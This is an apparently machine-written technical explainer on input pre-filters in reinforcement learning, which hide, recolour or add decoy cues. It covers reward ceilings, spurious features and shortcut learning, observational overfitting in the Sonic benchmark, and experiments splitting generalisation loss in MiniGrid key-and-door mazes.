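# Input pre-filters in reinforcement learning: hiding, recolouring and adding cues to control what an agent can use

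## What an input pre-filter does to an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings return a score, and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scored well. An input pre-filter is a fixed change that researchers apply to everything the agent observes, before it reaches the part of the agent that picks actions. A filter may black out a clock in the corner of a game screen, paint coloured keys grey, or draw false doors beside a real one. It leaves the game and its scoring unchanged, but changes the information the agent can act on and therefore the range of behaviour it can learn.

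### The loop of observation, action and reward

Training runs in a loop. The environment (a game, a maze, a simulated robot) sends the agent an observation, which may be an image or a list of sensor readings. The agent takes an action, and the environment advances one step and returns a new observation and a number, the reward. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard software library for such experiments. Its two main commands are "reset", which starts an episode and returns the first observation, and "step", which passes an action to the environment and returns the resulting observation and reward.

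*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presents MiniGrid, a library of small tiled mazes in which an agent chooses among seven actions, such as turning left, moving forward or picking up an object. In one task, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. It earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so finishing in half the permitted steps earns 0.55. Because the reward for success depends only on how quickly the agent finishes, an agent that located the door earns the same as one that replayed a memorised route in the same number of steps.

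The policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to raise the reward. The notation a ~ π(x) means that the agent draws its action a from the probabilities that π assigns when the observation is x. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) splits the policy of an image-based agent in two. An encoder, called the recognition policy, condenses the image into a shorter internal representation, and a decision policy turns that representation into an action. Training normally tunes both at once, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one caused a failure.

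Failures tend to appear when the agent moves from its training environment to a test environment that differs in some way, such as in its colours, its background or the agent's starting position. Researchers measure the agent's reward in the test environment without training it further.

Imitation learning trains a policy from a demonstrator's example, without a reward from the environment. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns to copy the demonstrator's recorded actions. The same filters can be used in imitation learning without changes, because its policies also map observations to actions and can also learn to rely on the wrong cue.

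### Three ways to make observations look alike

An agent with a pre-filter F acts by a ~ π(F(x)), where an ordinary agent acts by a ~ π(x). Gymnasium has a general interface for such functions, and the Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers* page lists ready-made ones that turn images grey or keep only named parts of an observation. One example on that page adds a step counter to the observation in a pole-balancing task, then filters out everything else, so an agent would have to balance the pole using only the step count.

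The filters in the experiments perform three operations. A mask deletes or blanks out part of the observation. A recolouring gives objects of different colours one shared colour. A decoy removes information by adding a false object, so that the agent cannot pick out the true one. In each case, the filter F makes two different observations, x₁ and x₂, identical, so F(x₁) = F(x₂). For example, masking a clock makes all screens that differ only in the time look identical. If a door may stand at the north, centre or south of a wall, a filter that draws a door at all three places makes the three mazes look the same.

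MiniGrid suits recolouring well because its observations are not photographs. The agent receives a grid of 7 × 7 tiles with three numbers per tile, one each for the object's type, its colour and its state. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants*, a door has type 4 and a key type 5, grey is colour 5, and the states 0, 1 and 2 stand for open, closed and locked. A filter that paints keys and doors grey takes a few lines:

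```
function F(image):                    # 7 x 7 tiles, 3 numbers each
    out = copy of image
    for each tile (i, j):
        if out[i, j, 0] is 4 or 5:    # channel 0: type (door or key)
            out[i, j, 1] = 5          # channel 1: colour, now grey
    return out                        # channel 2: state, untouched

at every step:
    x = observation["image"]
    a = draw an action from π(F(x))
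```

To mask the door instead, the filter would overwrite all three of the door's numbers with 0, the code for an unseen tile. A decoy filter would write the numbers of a locked door onto chosen wall tiles, and would have to reposition them as the agent's view moves and turns.

The code also shows how easily a filter can miss a cue. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues explain that a MiniGrid observation contains an image, the direction the agent faces and a written instruction, which in some tasks names the colour of the target object. The function above leaves that text unchanged. A wrapper in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* keeps only the image, so it can serve as a ready-made mask for the instruction.

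### The ceiling on reward

An agent without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone. Once F has made two observations identical, such an agent must respond to both in the same way (or with the same probabilities, if it acts partly at random). It follows that a filter can never raise the best reward available in a given environment. Any policy π that works behind the filter has an unfiltered twin, π′(x) = π(F(x)), which behaves identically, so everything the filtered agent can do was already possible. The reverse does not hold. Writing V for the total reward a policy can expect:

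max V(π with F) ≤ max V(π without F)

Hüyük and colleagues treat the filter as part of the encoder. They define recognition regret as the gap between the best reward overall and the best reward any decision policy can reach with a given encoder. The gap is zero if the same action is best for all the observations the encoder merges, and positive otherwise. For example, if a red door leads to the goal and a blue one to a dead end, painting both grey lowers the best reward the agent can reach.

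A toy world from the same paper illustrates this numerically. It has three states, 0, 1 and 2, and gives a reward of 1 for each step spent in state 2. Action 1 moves the agent up a state, or from 2 back to 0. Action 0 moves it from 2 to 1, and from 0 or 1 to 0. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by 0.9ᵏ. Starting from 0, the best plan is to climb to 2 and then alternate between 2 and 1, which is worth 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 4.263. If the observation is blanked out entirely, a memoryless agent can do no better than repeat action 1 forever. It then reaches state 2 on every third step instead of every second, which is worth 0.9² + 0.9⁵ + … = 2.989.

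Memory changes the second figure. This world is deterministic, so an agent that counts its steps can play up, up, down, up, down with a blank screen and collect the full 4.263. The ceiling still holds when both agents have memory, since an agent with the full observation could ignore part of it. However, hiding something at one moment no longer hides it permanently.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, blanked the whole screen of the video game Pong with probability one half at each step. Their agent received one frame at a time, and a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but its network carried a memory from step to step and it played well. In one task from *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) cropped the player's inventory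 out of the survival game Crafter and found that memory made up for only part of the loss. Three kinds of agent with memory all scored higher than a memoryless agent given the same cropped images, but lower than an agent that could see the inventory.

How much hidden information an agent can recover through memory depends on what its other observations reveal. In the Battleship task, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit, but a record of past shots and their results gives it everything a player could fairly know. If the filter turns a door grey in every frame, memory can't recover the door's colour unless the agent can find it out by trying the door.

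The ceiling applies to the best possible policy, which training often fails to reach. Tao and colleagues also trained agents on simulated walking robots with some sensor readings removed, and agents with memory frequently outscored memoryless agents that had all the readings. This does not violate the inequality, because the agents differed in memory as well as in the filter.

### Why a filter can still raise test reward

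If a filter can only lower the ceiling, its benefit has to come from somewhere else. The toy world shows where. Each of its images shows the current state as a coloured digit (0 in red, 1 in green, 2 in blue), with the elapsed time in a corner. Hüyük and colleagues then define a test environment in which the digits are grey and the episode starts in state 1. The best possible reward there is 4.737. Policies that depend on different parts of the image fare as follows:

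| What the policy uses | Reward in training | Reward at test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the digit | 4.263 | 4.737 |
| Colour of the digit | 4.263 | 2.360 |
| Elapsed time | 4.263 | 0.900 |

The policies in all three rows reach the maximum training reward, so training reward can't distinguish them. Which one an agent learns depends on accidents of the network and the training procedure. A filter that masks the time and recolours the digits grey removes the lower two options and leaves the first. The best training reward is still 4.263, but now only policies that also work at test can reach it. If the filter had hidden the digits and left the time visible, training reward would have been just as high, but the agent would certainly have failed at test (the section "Why a shortcut can survive the filter" covers such cases).

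Colour and time in this example are spurious features: they predict the right action in training but not in the test environment. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature to earn reward is a shortcut. Hüyük and colleagues distinguish these from irrelevant features, which have no bearing on the right action but can still upset the agent. For example, a learner driver who has practised on a single route might brake whenever she passes a certain bakery, because the traffic light stands just behind it. The bakery is a spurious feature, and she will run the first red light in another town. The colour of the car in front is irrelevant to when she should brake, but if every car on her route was white or black, a bright orange one might distract her enough to brake late. A feature can be both spurious and irrelevant, and the right filter handles both problems.

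A pre-filter can also reduce overfitting, even when the environment stays the same. In *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) studied agents that must learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, and split an agent's lost reward into two parts. Bias is the reward the agent would lose even with unlimited data because its input lacks something useful. Overfitting is the further loss from mistaking chance patterns in limited data for real ones. Merging observations increases bias and reduces overfitting, because it leaves fewer policies to choose among. With seven actions and three distinct observations, there are 7³ = 343 deterministic policies, but only 7 if a filter merges the three observations.

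They also prove an upper limit on the bias, 2εR/(1 − γ)³, where R is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount (0.9 in the toy world), and ε measures how far the reduced input can shift the agent's best estimate of the true state. The limit is loose. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 it is 2,000ε, but no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the limit is informative only when ε is below 0.005. It supports the claim that a filter adds very little bias if it discards almost no useful information, but it gives little guidance on filters that hide a whole object.

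### Filters in training, at test, or in both

Researchers usually keep the filter on during both training and testing, so the policy gets the same kind of input in both. Other experiments apply it only at test. Hüyük and colleagues trained agents normally on mazes and on Pong, then set randomly chosen pixels to zero. Reward fell as the share of missing pixels grew, and retraining the decision policy on the damaged images recovered little of the loss. Hausknecht and Stone trained agents on nine ordinary Atari games, then tested them with flickering screens. Agents with and without memory both lost much of their score, though those with memory kept more. Such a drop is weak evidence about which cue an agent relied on, since a policy may also fail simply because it never saw blanked images in training.

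If the filter is applied only in training, the raw observations at test are new to the agent. This does no harm when the filter would leave the test observations unchanged, as when it paints keys grey and the test keys are already grey. Hausknecht and Stone found another harmless case: an agent trained with a flickering screen scored better the more often the screen was visible at test. Half of its training frames had been complete, so it had already learned from full screens.

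Flicker and random pixel loss also differ from a strict pre-filter, which always gives the same output for the same input. Random data augmentation changes the input differently each time, for instance by giving every training image a new tint, and researchers usually switch it off at test. It makes a cue unreliable during training, so training favours policies that ignore it. A fixed filter removes the cue entirely, so the policy cannot use it, but somebody must know beforehand which cue to remove.

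When researchers know what to filter, they use pre-filters either to remove a cue that lets an agent take a shortcut, or to build agents with a chosen bias and study how they fail. Hüyük and colleagues built their key-and-door agents for the second purpose. They hid the colour from one agent and the true door from another, so they knew the cause of each failure before they tried to measure it.

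## Blacking out the scoreboard in Sonic

In an early attempt to remove a misleading cue, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) covered the scoreboard in the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog with a black rectangle. They found that their agents' policies depended on the scoreboard's clock, and that covering the scoreboard raised the agents' reward on new levels by about a tenth. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* gave the problem its name. An agent overfits in this way when it does well in training by using features of its observations that have no bearing on how the game works, and does worse where those features change.

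### A game that a clock can play

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) built the benchmark from 58 levels of three Sonic games, with 47 for training and 11 for testing. The test levels mostly reuse objects and textures from the training levels in new layouts. About 15 times a second, the agent receives a colour image of the screen and presses a combination of buttons. Its reward grows as Sonic moves right and totals 9,000 at the end of a level, whatever the level's length, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for finishing quickly.

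Song and colleagues trained their policies until they earned a reward of 5,000, then tested them on the 11 unseen levels. That reward was about as high as agents reached on this benchmark at the time. Nichol and colleagues' best jointly trained agent averaged 5,084 on the training levels.

To see what the policies used, Song and colleagues drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer at the top left. The timer helps predict the ground ahead only because a level always starts in the same place and an agent that runs right at a steady pace reaches the same pit at about the same second each time. If the agent slowed down, the timer would no longer predict its position. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) calls this effect policy confounding, in which the agent's own habits create the link between a cue and the reward.

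Nichol and colleagues had already found that an agent could make progress in Sonic without using the screen image. Their script tried out runs and jumps, and replayed its best button sequences more and more often. With a million steps of practice on each test level, it averaged a score of 1,904, against 1,489 for a standard learning algorithm with the same practice. The benchmark delays a quarter of all actions by one sixtieth of a second to make exact replay harder, but memorised routes evidently still worked.

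Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the full training reward of 5,000. This is better evidence than the saliency maps because it shows that the scoreboard alone is enough to earn that reward (the section "Why a shortcut can survive the filter" covers this as a general check). It doesn't show how much an agent with the whole screen relies on the scoreboard, and they give no test score for the scoreboard-only agent.

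The result is also a little puzzling, because an agent that saw only a clock would have to follow the same timetable of button presses on all 47 levels. Sonic's scoreboard also shows the score and the number of rings collected, which may have helped the agent tell levels apart. But in the version published in 2020, Song and colleagues describe the agent as seeing only the timer, and they don't explain how it distinguished the levels.

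### The size of the gain

Song and colleagues used a filter that blacked out only the scoreboard. They tried it with two image-processing networks, a small one (NatureCNN) and a deeper one (IMPALA). The table gives the mean reward on the unseen levels.

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard blacked out | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 (8.5%) |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 (10.6%) |

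The gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40. Song and colleagues don't give the number of runs, so a proper significance test isn't possible, but both networks improved by a similar amount, so the effect is probably real.

Blacking out the scoreboard closed little of the gap between training and test reward. NatureCNN's reward fell from 5,000 in training to 1,052 at test, and the rectangle recovered 89 of the 3,948 lost, or about 2%. For IMPALA, it recovered 3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Song and colleagues split the test levels into several starting positions, and an agent that starts halfway along a level may have less reward left to collect. Even so, the clock can't have been the main reason for the poor test scores, unless the agents relied on other cues in its place once it was hidden.

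The rectangle did not cover the clouds and background textures that the saliency maps also highlighted. These slide backwards as Sonic moves forwards, so they track progress much as the clock does. Part of the gap may be unrelated to misleading cues, since new layouts call for jumps and detours that the agent may not have learned from 47 levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper on a later set of games, attributes the trouble with the Sonic benchmark to its small number of training levels.

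### Shared and level-specific parts

Sonic mixes these causes together, so Song and colleagues built a model that isolates one of them. An underlying state s, such as the positions of all the objects in a game, evolves by the same rules and earns the same rewards on every level. Only its appearance changes. On level θ the agent observes

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f(s) is the part of the observation that looks the same on every level, such as the player's character, the monsters and the items. g_θ(s) is the part that changes with the level, such as the background, and h combines the two into one observation. Both parts may contain enough information to choose the right action, but only a rule based on f carries over to a new level. A policy that ignores g_θ earns the same reward on every level, so a pre-filter that removed all of g_θ would eliminate the gap between training and test reward.

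Song and colleagues suggest that the Sonic scoreboard can count as part of g_θ, but it fits only loosely. The clock looks the same on every level, while the relation between its reading and Sonic's position changes. Real Sonic levels also differ in layout, which the model omits by design.

### A family of equally good policies

The model becomes exact in a linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state is a list of numbers, each action shifts it linearly, and the agent receives a penalty that grows with the squares of the state and the action. The observation stacks two copies of the state, each transformed by a matrix, o = (W_c s, W_θ s). W_c is the same on all levels, and Song and colleagues drew W_θ at random for each level. Both matrices satisfy WᵀW = I, so an agent can recover the whole state from either copy.

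Suppose the best action is a = P s. A policy can compute it from the shared copy, from the level-specific copy, or from any blend of the two:

a = α P W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = α P s + (1 − α) P s = P s

On a single training level, the weight α cancels out, so every value of α is optimal, just as shape, colour and time all worked equally well in the toy world of coloured digits. On a new level with matrix W_θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α) P W_θᵀW_θ′ s, which is mostly noise, so only α = 1 works on every level.

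One might hope that training would settle on α = 1 anyway. Song and colleagues show that it does not in a one-step version of the problem, and the reason is visible when the state is a single number s. The agent picks an action a, the state becomes s + a, and the cost is ½(s + a)², so the best action is −s. The observation consists of s itself and a long list of numbers s·w, where w is a list of length 1 that differs from level to level. The policy has a weight k for the shared part and a list of weights v for the other, so its action is (k + v·w)s. If s has a variance of 1, the average cost is ½e², where e = 1 + k + v·w is the remaining error. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small distance η in the direction that lowers the cost fastest:

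```
k  ←  k − η e
v  ←  v − η e w
```

Since w·w = 1, each step changes k and v·w by the same amount. If both start at zero, they reach −½ together, where e = 0 and both updates stop. The agent has then learned α = ½, and moving the remaining weight onto the shared part would not lower the training loss.

On a new level whose w is at right angles to the old one, this agent cancels only half of s. Its cost is 0.125, compared with 0 for the ideal policy and 0.5 for doing nothing. Random starting weights increase the cost. Gradient descent changes v only along w, so any other component of v keeps its initial value. That component has no effect on the training level but disturbs the action on others. By the formula that Song and colleagues prove, starting weights with a variance of 1 add about 0.75 to the cost in this example, so the trained agent does worse on a new level than one that does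 nothing.

More training levels help. If the level-specific parts of m levels have nothing in common and the weights start at zero, the shared part ends up with a weight of m/(m + 1). For 47 levels that is 47/48, which would nearly solve the problem. Training on Sonic's 47 levels did not solve it, though the formula's assumption also fails there because the clock looks the same in every level.

The same arithmetic suggests why masking only some of the cues brings only a partial gain. Suppose the level-specific part contains two equally strong cues, a clock and some clouds. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives the shared part and each cue a third of the weight. If a filter masks the clock, the shared part and the clouds get half each. The loss on a new level falls from 0.22 to 0.125, but the clouds take on some of the clock's weight.

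How much an agent relies on such cues also depends on its network. In the full multi-step control problem, Song and colleagues found that extra linear layers narrowed the gap between training and test performance, although a stack of linear layers can represent only what a single one can. They also trained image networks on g_θ alone, so that the networks could succeed only by memorising the levels. NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA 2 but not 5. A larger IMPALA network failed even at 2, despite having the most weights of the three.

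### Observational overfitting since 2019

The Sonic result is now mainly of historical interest, but the term is still used. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) adopted it in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and tried a remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the cue. They randomly swapped neighbouring positions in the network's internal maps of the image during training, but not at test, to weaken the link between reward and the exact placement of scenery.

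A filter can work almost perfectly when researchers know every misleading cue. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a pole-balancing task with extra inputs that predicted the right action in training and turned into noise at test. An agent that received only the real physical measurements avoided 99.8 to 100% of the loss, while covering the scoreboard in Sonic with a rectangle avoided 2 to 3%. The researchers could remove every misleading input in the pole-balancing task because they had added those inputs themselves.

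Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, came close to testing the f and g model in a real platform game. They kept the rules and rewards fixed and changed only how the game looked. Across ten changes of background, the average success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.42, which is lower than the 0.59 that a policy achieves by always running right and jumping. The variety of the training backgrounds mattered a great deal:

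| Training background | Test background | Share of success lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Random noise | 98.9% |
| One image | A different image | 9.6% |
| Three images | A different image | None |

If anything, these figures overstate how well the agents did, because Cherepanov and colleagues used the best result each run reached at any point in training. They also measure something slightly different from the Sonic experiment. A plain black background contains no information about progress, so the agents in the first row can't have used it as a shortcut, and they failed because an irrelevant feature had changed.

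A modern counterpart of the black rectangle masks everything in the frame except the objects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) did this for Atari games using a simple object detector. Their agents scored as well as ordinary ones or better, and coped better with changed colours, but changes to a game's rules still disrupted their play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports the same pattern for a range of agents with object-based inputs.

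In the river game Riverraid, a mask of this kind hid the river. The masked agents still scored about 8,000 on the normal game, the same as agents that saw the full screen. On a variant with a different river, however, the masked agents scored only about 2,700 to 2,900, while the agents with the full screen scored 6,689. The mask had removed something the agents needed, but this didn't show in their scores on the normal game.

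Similar shortcuts appear in language-model agents that choose between tools. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), factual questions came with a particular pair of answer tags and usually needed a web search, while mathematics questions needed running code. After training, adding the tags to a mathematics question led the agent to search the web.

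## Grey keys and false doors in a maze

New Sonic levels change the layout and the scenery together, so researchers can't tell from a low test score which change caused it. In a small maze, they can repaint a key and leave everything else the same. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) did this in *Invariant Policy Optimization* and found that an unfamiliar key colour reduced a standard agent's reward by about 15%. Hüyük and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2025) made the colours misleading as well as unfamiliar, and measured how much of each failure came from the encoder and how much from the decision policy.

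### Training on red and green keys

The coloured-key task is a version of MiniGrid's key-and-door task. It has the same reward formula, mazes of 5 × 5 tiles and a limit of 250 steps. Sonar and colleagues trained agents on 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green, and tested them on 50 layouts with grey keys. They chose grey because MiniGrid stores red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so a network that has only received 0 or 1 for the key's colour in training receives 5 in testing.

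They compared their own method, invariant policy optimisation, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran PPO on the red and green mazes pooled together. The table gives mean rewards over ten training runs, with the standard deviation between runs for the grey keys.

| Training method | Red keys | Green keys | Grey keys (unseen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
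| PPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| Invariant policy optimisation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

A reward of 0.94 corresponds to about 17 steps. From the averages alone, the drop to 0.80 could mean that the agent still always reached the goal but took about 56 steps, or that it failed in about 15% of the mazes and was as quick as before in the rest.

The invariance method looks for a representation on which the same decision policy is best for every training colour. The version for this task has no separate encoder, only one policy for red mazes and one for green. Each policy scores every action, and the agent averages the two scores and turns the averages into probabilities. Training alternates between adjusting the red policy to raise the joint agent's reward on red mazes, with the green policy fixed, and adjusting the green policy to raise it on green mazes, with the red policy fixed.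 Sonar and colleagues draw on a result from supervised learning to argue that if neither policy can improve on its own, the joint agent is optimal for both colours.

The evidence that this helps with grey keys is weak. The gain of 0.05 is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The narrower spread between runs is more convincing. The method also did well on the linear control problem from the previous section, in which part of the observation changes from level to level. After training on five levels with 1,000 distracting inputs, the average cost on new levels was 78.6 for ordinary gradient descent and 52.3 for the invariance method. A controller that saw the true state had a cost of 32.1.

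If a filter had painted every key grey, plain PPO would have earned the full training reward on the grey mazes, because the test keys would have looked just like the training keys. Sonar and colleagues wanted a method that works without anyone naming the feature to ignore. Training on only red and green keys can't fully teach an agent to ignore colour, because a network may treat the codes for red (0) and green (1) alike and still react to the code for grey (5).

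Colour is irrelevant in this task by design. Both colours occur with many layouts, so the key's colour does not indicate where the door is. The agent loses reward because a new colour disrupts its behaviour, and there is no shortcut for a filter to block.

### Dividing the loss between encoder and decision policy

Hüyük and colleagues wanted to know which part of an agent was at fault in failures like these. They compare three rewards, all measured in the test environment:

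```
A = reward of the agent as it came out of training
B = reward after retraining only its decision policy in the test environment
C = reward of an agent trained entirely in the test environment

generalisation regret  =  C − A
recognition part       =  C − B
decision part          =  B − A
```

Generalisation regret is the reward an agent loses because it was trained in the training environment instead of the test environment. To obtain B, the researchers freeze the encoder and retrain the decision policy. If this recovers the lost reward, the encoder must already have been passing on everything the task needs, and the loss belongs to the decision part. Any loss that remains after retraining belongs to the recognition part.

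A more common measure, generalisation error, subtracts the test reward from the training reward. It can mislead when one environment offers more reward than the other. In the toy world of coloured digits, a policy that uses the digits' shapes earns the best possible reward in both environments, so its generalisation regret is 0, but its generalisation error is 4.263 − 4.737 = −0.474.

The split defines two kinds of failure. A representation is under-specific if the recognition part is large and the decision part relatively small. It holds too little information, often only a spurious feature, so the decision policy gets similar inputs in situations that call for different actions. A representation is over-specific if the decision part is larger. It holds what the task needs along with irrelevant details, and the decision policy treats two versions of the same situation as unrelated.

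The same division works within a single environment, where the causes of failure are easier to control. Suppose the encoder in the toy world reports a random digit one time in ten. The best reward any decision policy can reach falls from 4.263 to 3.992, a recognition regret of 0.271. If the decision policy also acts at random one step in ten, the reward falls further to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312. Hüyük and colleagues ran a similar check on real networks in a larger maze and in Pong. When they forced agents to take random actions during training, nearly all the loss was decision regret, as expected, because the encoders could still learn to read the screen.

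Within one environment, however, the measure has little practical use. The decision policy has already been trained there on top of its own encoder, so retraining it yields much the same policy and an estimated decision regret near zero. The estimate is informative when the test environment differs from the training environment. Computing it requires training agents in the test environment, so it is suited to diagnosing failures after they happen.

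### The coloured digits again

In the toy world, the policy that relied on colour earns 2.360 at test, against a best possible 4.737, so its generalisation regret is 2.377. On a grey digit, its encoder outputs one of the three states at random, so the decision policy takes action 1 two times in three, whatever the true state is.

To split the loss, one needs the best reward that a decision policy could get from such an encoder. Its output is pure noise, so the best plan is to repeat action 1, as with a blank screen. From state 1, where the test episodes start, this is worth

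0.9 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁷ + … = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9³) = 3.321

Hüyük and colleagues write down the same series but give its sum as 2.989, which is the value of starting in state 0. The correction moves about a third of a point from one part to the other:

| | As published | Recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition part | 4.737 − 2.989 = 1.748 | 4.737 − 3.321 = 1.416 |
| Decision part | 2.989 − 2.360 = 0.629 | 3.321 − 2.360 = 0.961 |
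| Total | 2.377 | 2.377 |

The recognition part falls from 74% of the loss to 60%. It is still the larger part, so the representation still counts as under-specific.

The encoder of the policy that relied on elapsed time distinguishes only the starting step, odd steps and even steps. In training, the agent learned to play up, up, down, up, down, and so on. From the new starting state, this sequence reaches state 2 once and then alternates between states 0 and 1 forever, which is worth 0.900. A retrained decision policy only has to swap its actions on odd and even steps to collect the full 4.737. The entire loss of 3.837 therefore comes from the decision policy. Hüyük and colleagues call this encoder over-specific.

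That label is strange for an encoder that ignores the digits and keeps only a spurious feature. It arises because the test environment always starts in the same state and has no randomness, so a clock is all an agent needs there too. If the test episodes instead started in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, a policy that read the digits would average 4.500. With the clock alone, the best decision policy would repeat action 1 and average 3.155, while the one learned in training would average 2.582. The recognition part would then be 1.345 and the decision part 0.573, and the same encoder would count as under-specific. The label therefore depends on the test as well as the encoder.

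### Three mazes, five agents

For the main experiment, Hüyük and colleagues built a maze on a 3 × 3 grid. A wall with a locked door separates the agent from the goal, and the agent has to pick up a key to get through. The door stands at the north end, the centre or the south end of the wall, each with probability one third.

The key and the door always have the same colour. In training, the north door is red, the centre door green and the south door blue. At test, every key and door is grey, a colour the agent has never seen. Colour has no effect on how the maze works, so it is an irrelevant feature, as in the coloured-key task. Here it is also spurious, because an agent can solve all three training mazes by memorising one route for each colour.

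All five agents use the same small networks for the encoder and the decision policy, trained with PPO for 50,000 steps. They differ in how they receive the maze.

- **Identity** has no filter.
- **HideColors** paints the key and the door grey.
- **HideDoor** adds decoys: false doors at the other positions, in the colour of the true one.
- **Blind** combines HideColors and HideDoor.
- **OneHot** keeps all the information but encodes it differently, with a separate input for each combination of object and colour.

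The table lists which mazes look the same to each agent at the start of an episode.

| Agent | The three training mazes | The three test mazes | Matches between training and test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | differ in door position and colour | differ in door position | none |
| HideColors | differ in door position | differ in door position | each training maze matches the test maze with the same door |
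| HideDoor | differ in colour | all identical | none |
| Blind | all identical | all identical | all six are identical |
| OneHot | differ in door position and colour | differ in door position | none |

OneHot is meant to make colour harder to ignore. It merges nothing, so it is not strictly a filter. In MiniGrid's ordinary encoding, a red door and a grey door differ only in the number for colour, whereas OneHot gives each its own input. The input for "grey door" is 0 throughout training, so training never adjusts its weights, which still have their random starting values at test.

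### The results

Hüyük and colleagues trained each agent five times and tested each trained agent on 1,024 episodes. They scaled the rewards so that regret is at most 1. The table gives means, with standard deviations over the five runs in brackets.

| Agent | Training regret | Generalisation regret | Recognition part | Decision part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | 0.002 (0.003) | 0.911 (0.171) | 0.264 (0.388) | 0.647 (0.365) |
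| HideColors | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.000 (0.000) |
| HideDoor | 0.070 (0.126) | 0.837 (0.157) | 0.607 (0.227) | 0.230 (0.217) |
| Blind | 0.279 (0.121) | 0.279 (0.121) | 0.256 (0.101) | 0.023 (0.028) |
| OneHot | 0.002 (0.003) | 0.968 (0.059) | 0.536 (0.342) | 0.432 (0.297) |

Without a filter, the agent solves the training mazes almost perfectly but loses 91% of the available reward when the key and door turn grey. Painting them grey from the start eliminates this loss.

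The perfect score of HideColors follows from the design of the experiment. With this filter on, the agent receives exactly the same input in the three test mazes as in the three training mazes, so any policy, even an untrained one, would earn the same in both. The training regret of 0.000 is informative because it shows that an agent can learn the task from the door's position alone. The choice of grey matters only if someone wants to switch the filter off after training. If the filter stays on during testing, painting everything purple would make the mazes match just as well. The experiment doesn't test how this agent would cope with a change that the filter doesn't remove, such as a longer wall or a fourth door position.

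OneHot, by contrast, receives the same information as Identity, but in a form where a grey door does not resemble a red one. It has the largest loss of the five.

The 91% loss is also far larger than PPO's 15% loss in the coloured-key task, although both tests replaced familiar colours with grey. Sonar and colleagues trained on 48 layouts in which the key's colour was unrelated to the route. Here there were only three mazes, each with its own colour, so the agent had much more reason to depend on colour and much less variety to learn from. The comparison is rough because the experiments also differ in other ways, including reward scaling.

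### What the colour was worth

Identity, HideColors, HideDoor and Blind cover every combination of two cues. Each cell gives the training regret and then the generalisation regret.

| | Colour visible | Colour hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **True door identifiable** | 0.002, then 0.911 | 0.000, then 0.000 |
| **True door hidden among false ones** | 0.070, then 0.837 | 0.279, then 0.279 |

HideDoor removes the cue the agent should use and leaves the misleading one in view. Colour still identifies the door in training, so training regret is only 0.070. When Blind hides the colour too, training regret rises to 0.279. Colour therefore lowers training regret by about 0.21 for an agent that can't pick out the true door. If the true door is visible, colour adds nothing, because either cue can replace the other (the section "Why a shortcut can survive the filter" covers the general case).

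The Blind agent did surprisingly well, losing only 0.279. If it had always walked to the same door, it would have failed in two mazes out of three and lost about 0.67. It must have got through the true door more often, presumably by trying one door after another, since testing a decoy reveals that it is false.

All six mazes look the same to Blind, so it earns exactly as much reward at test as in training. Yet its generalisation regret is 0.279. The agent it is compared with must therefore see the maze unfiltered, because an agent trained at test behind the same filter would have done no better. For Blind, generalisation regret measures only the reward lost because of the filter. Hüyük and colleagues define overfitting as a high generalisation regret despite a relatively low training regret. By that definition Blind has not overfitted, although its representation is extremely under-specific.

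HideDoor and Blind receive the same observations at test, with grey doors at all three positions, but HideDoor loses 0.837 and Blind only 0.279. The gap comes entirely from what they learned. In training, HideDoor could go straight to the door that matched the colour, while Blind had to find a way of searching. Hiding the misleading cue as well as the useful one lowered the training reward but raised the test reward.

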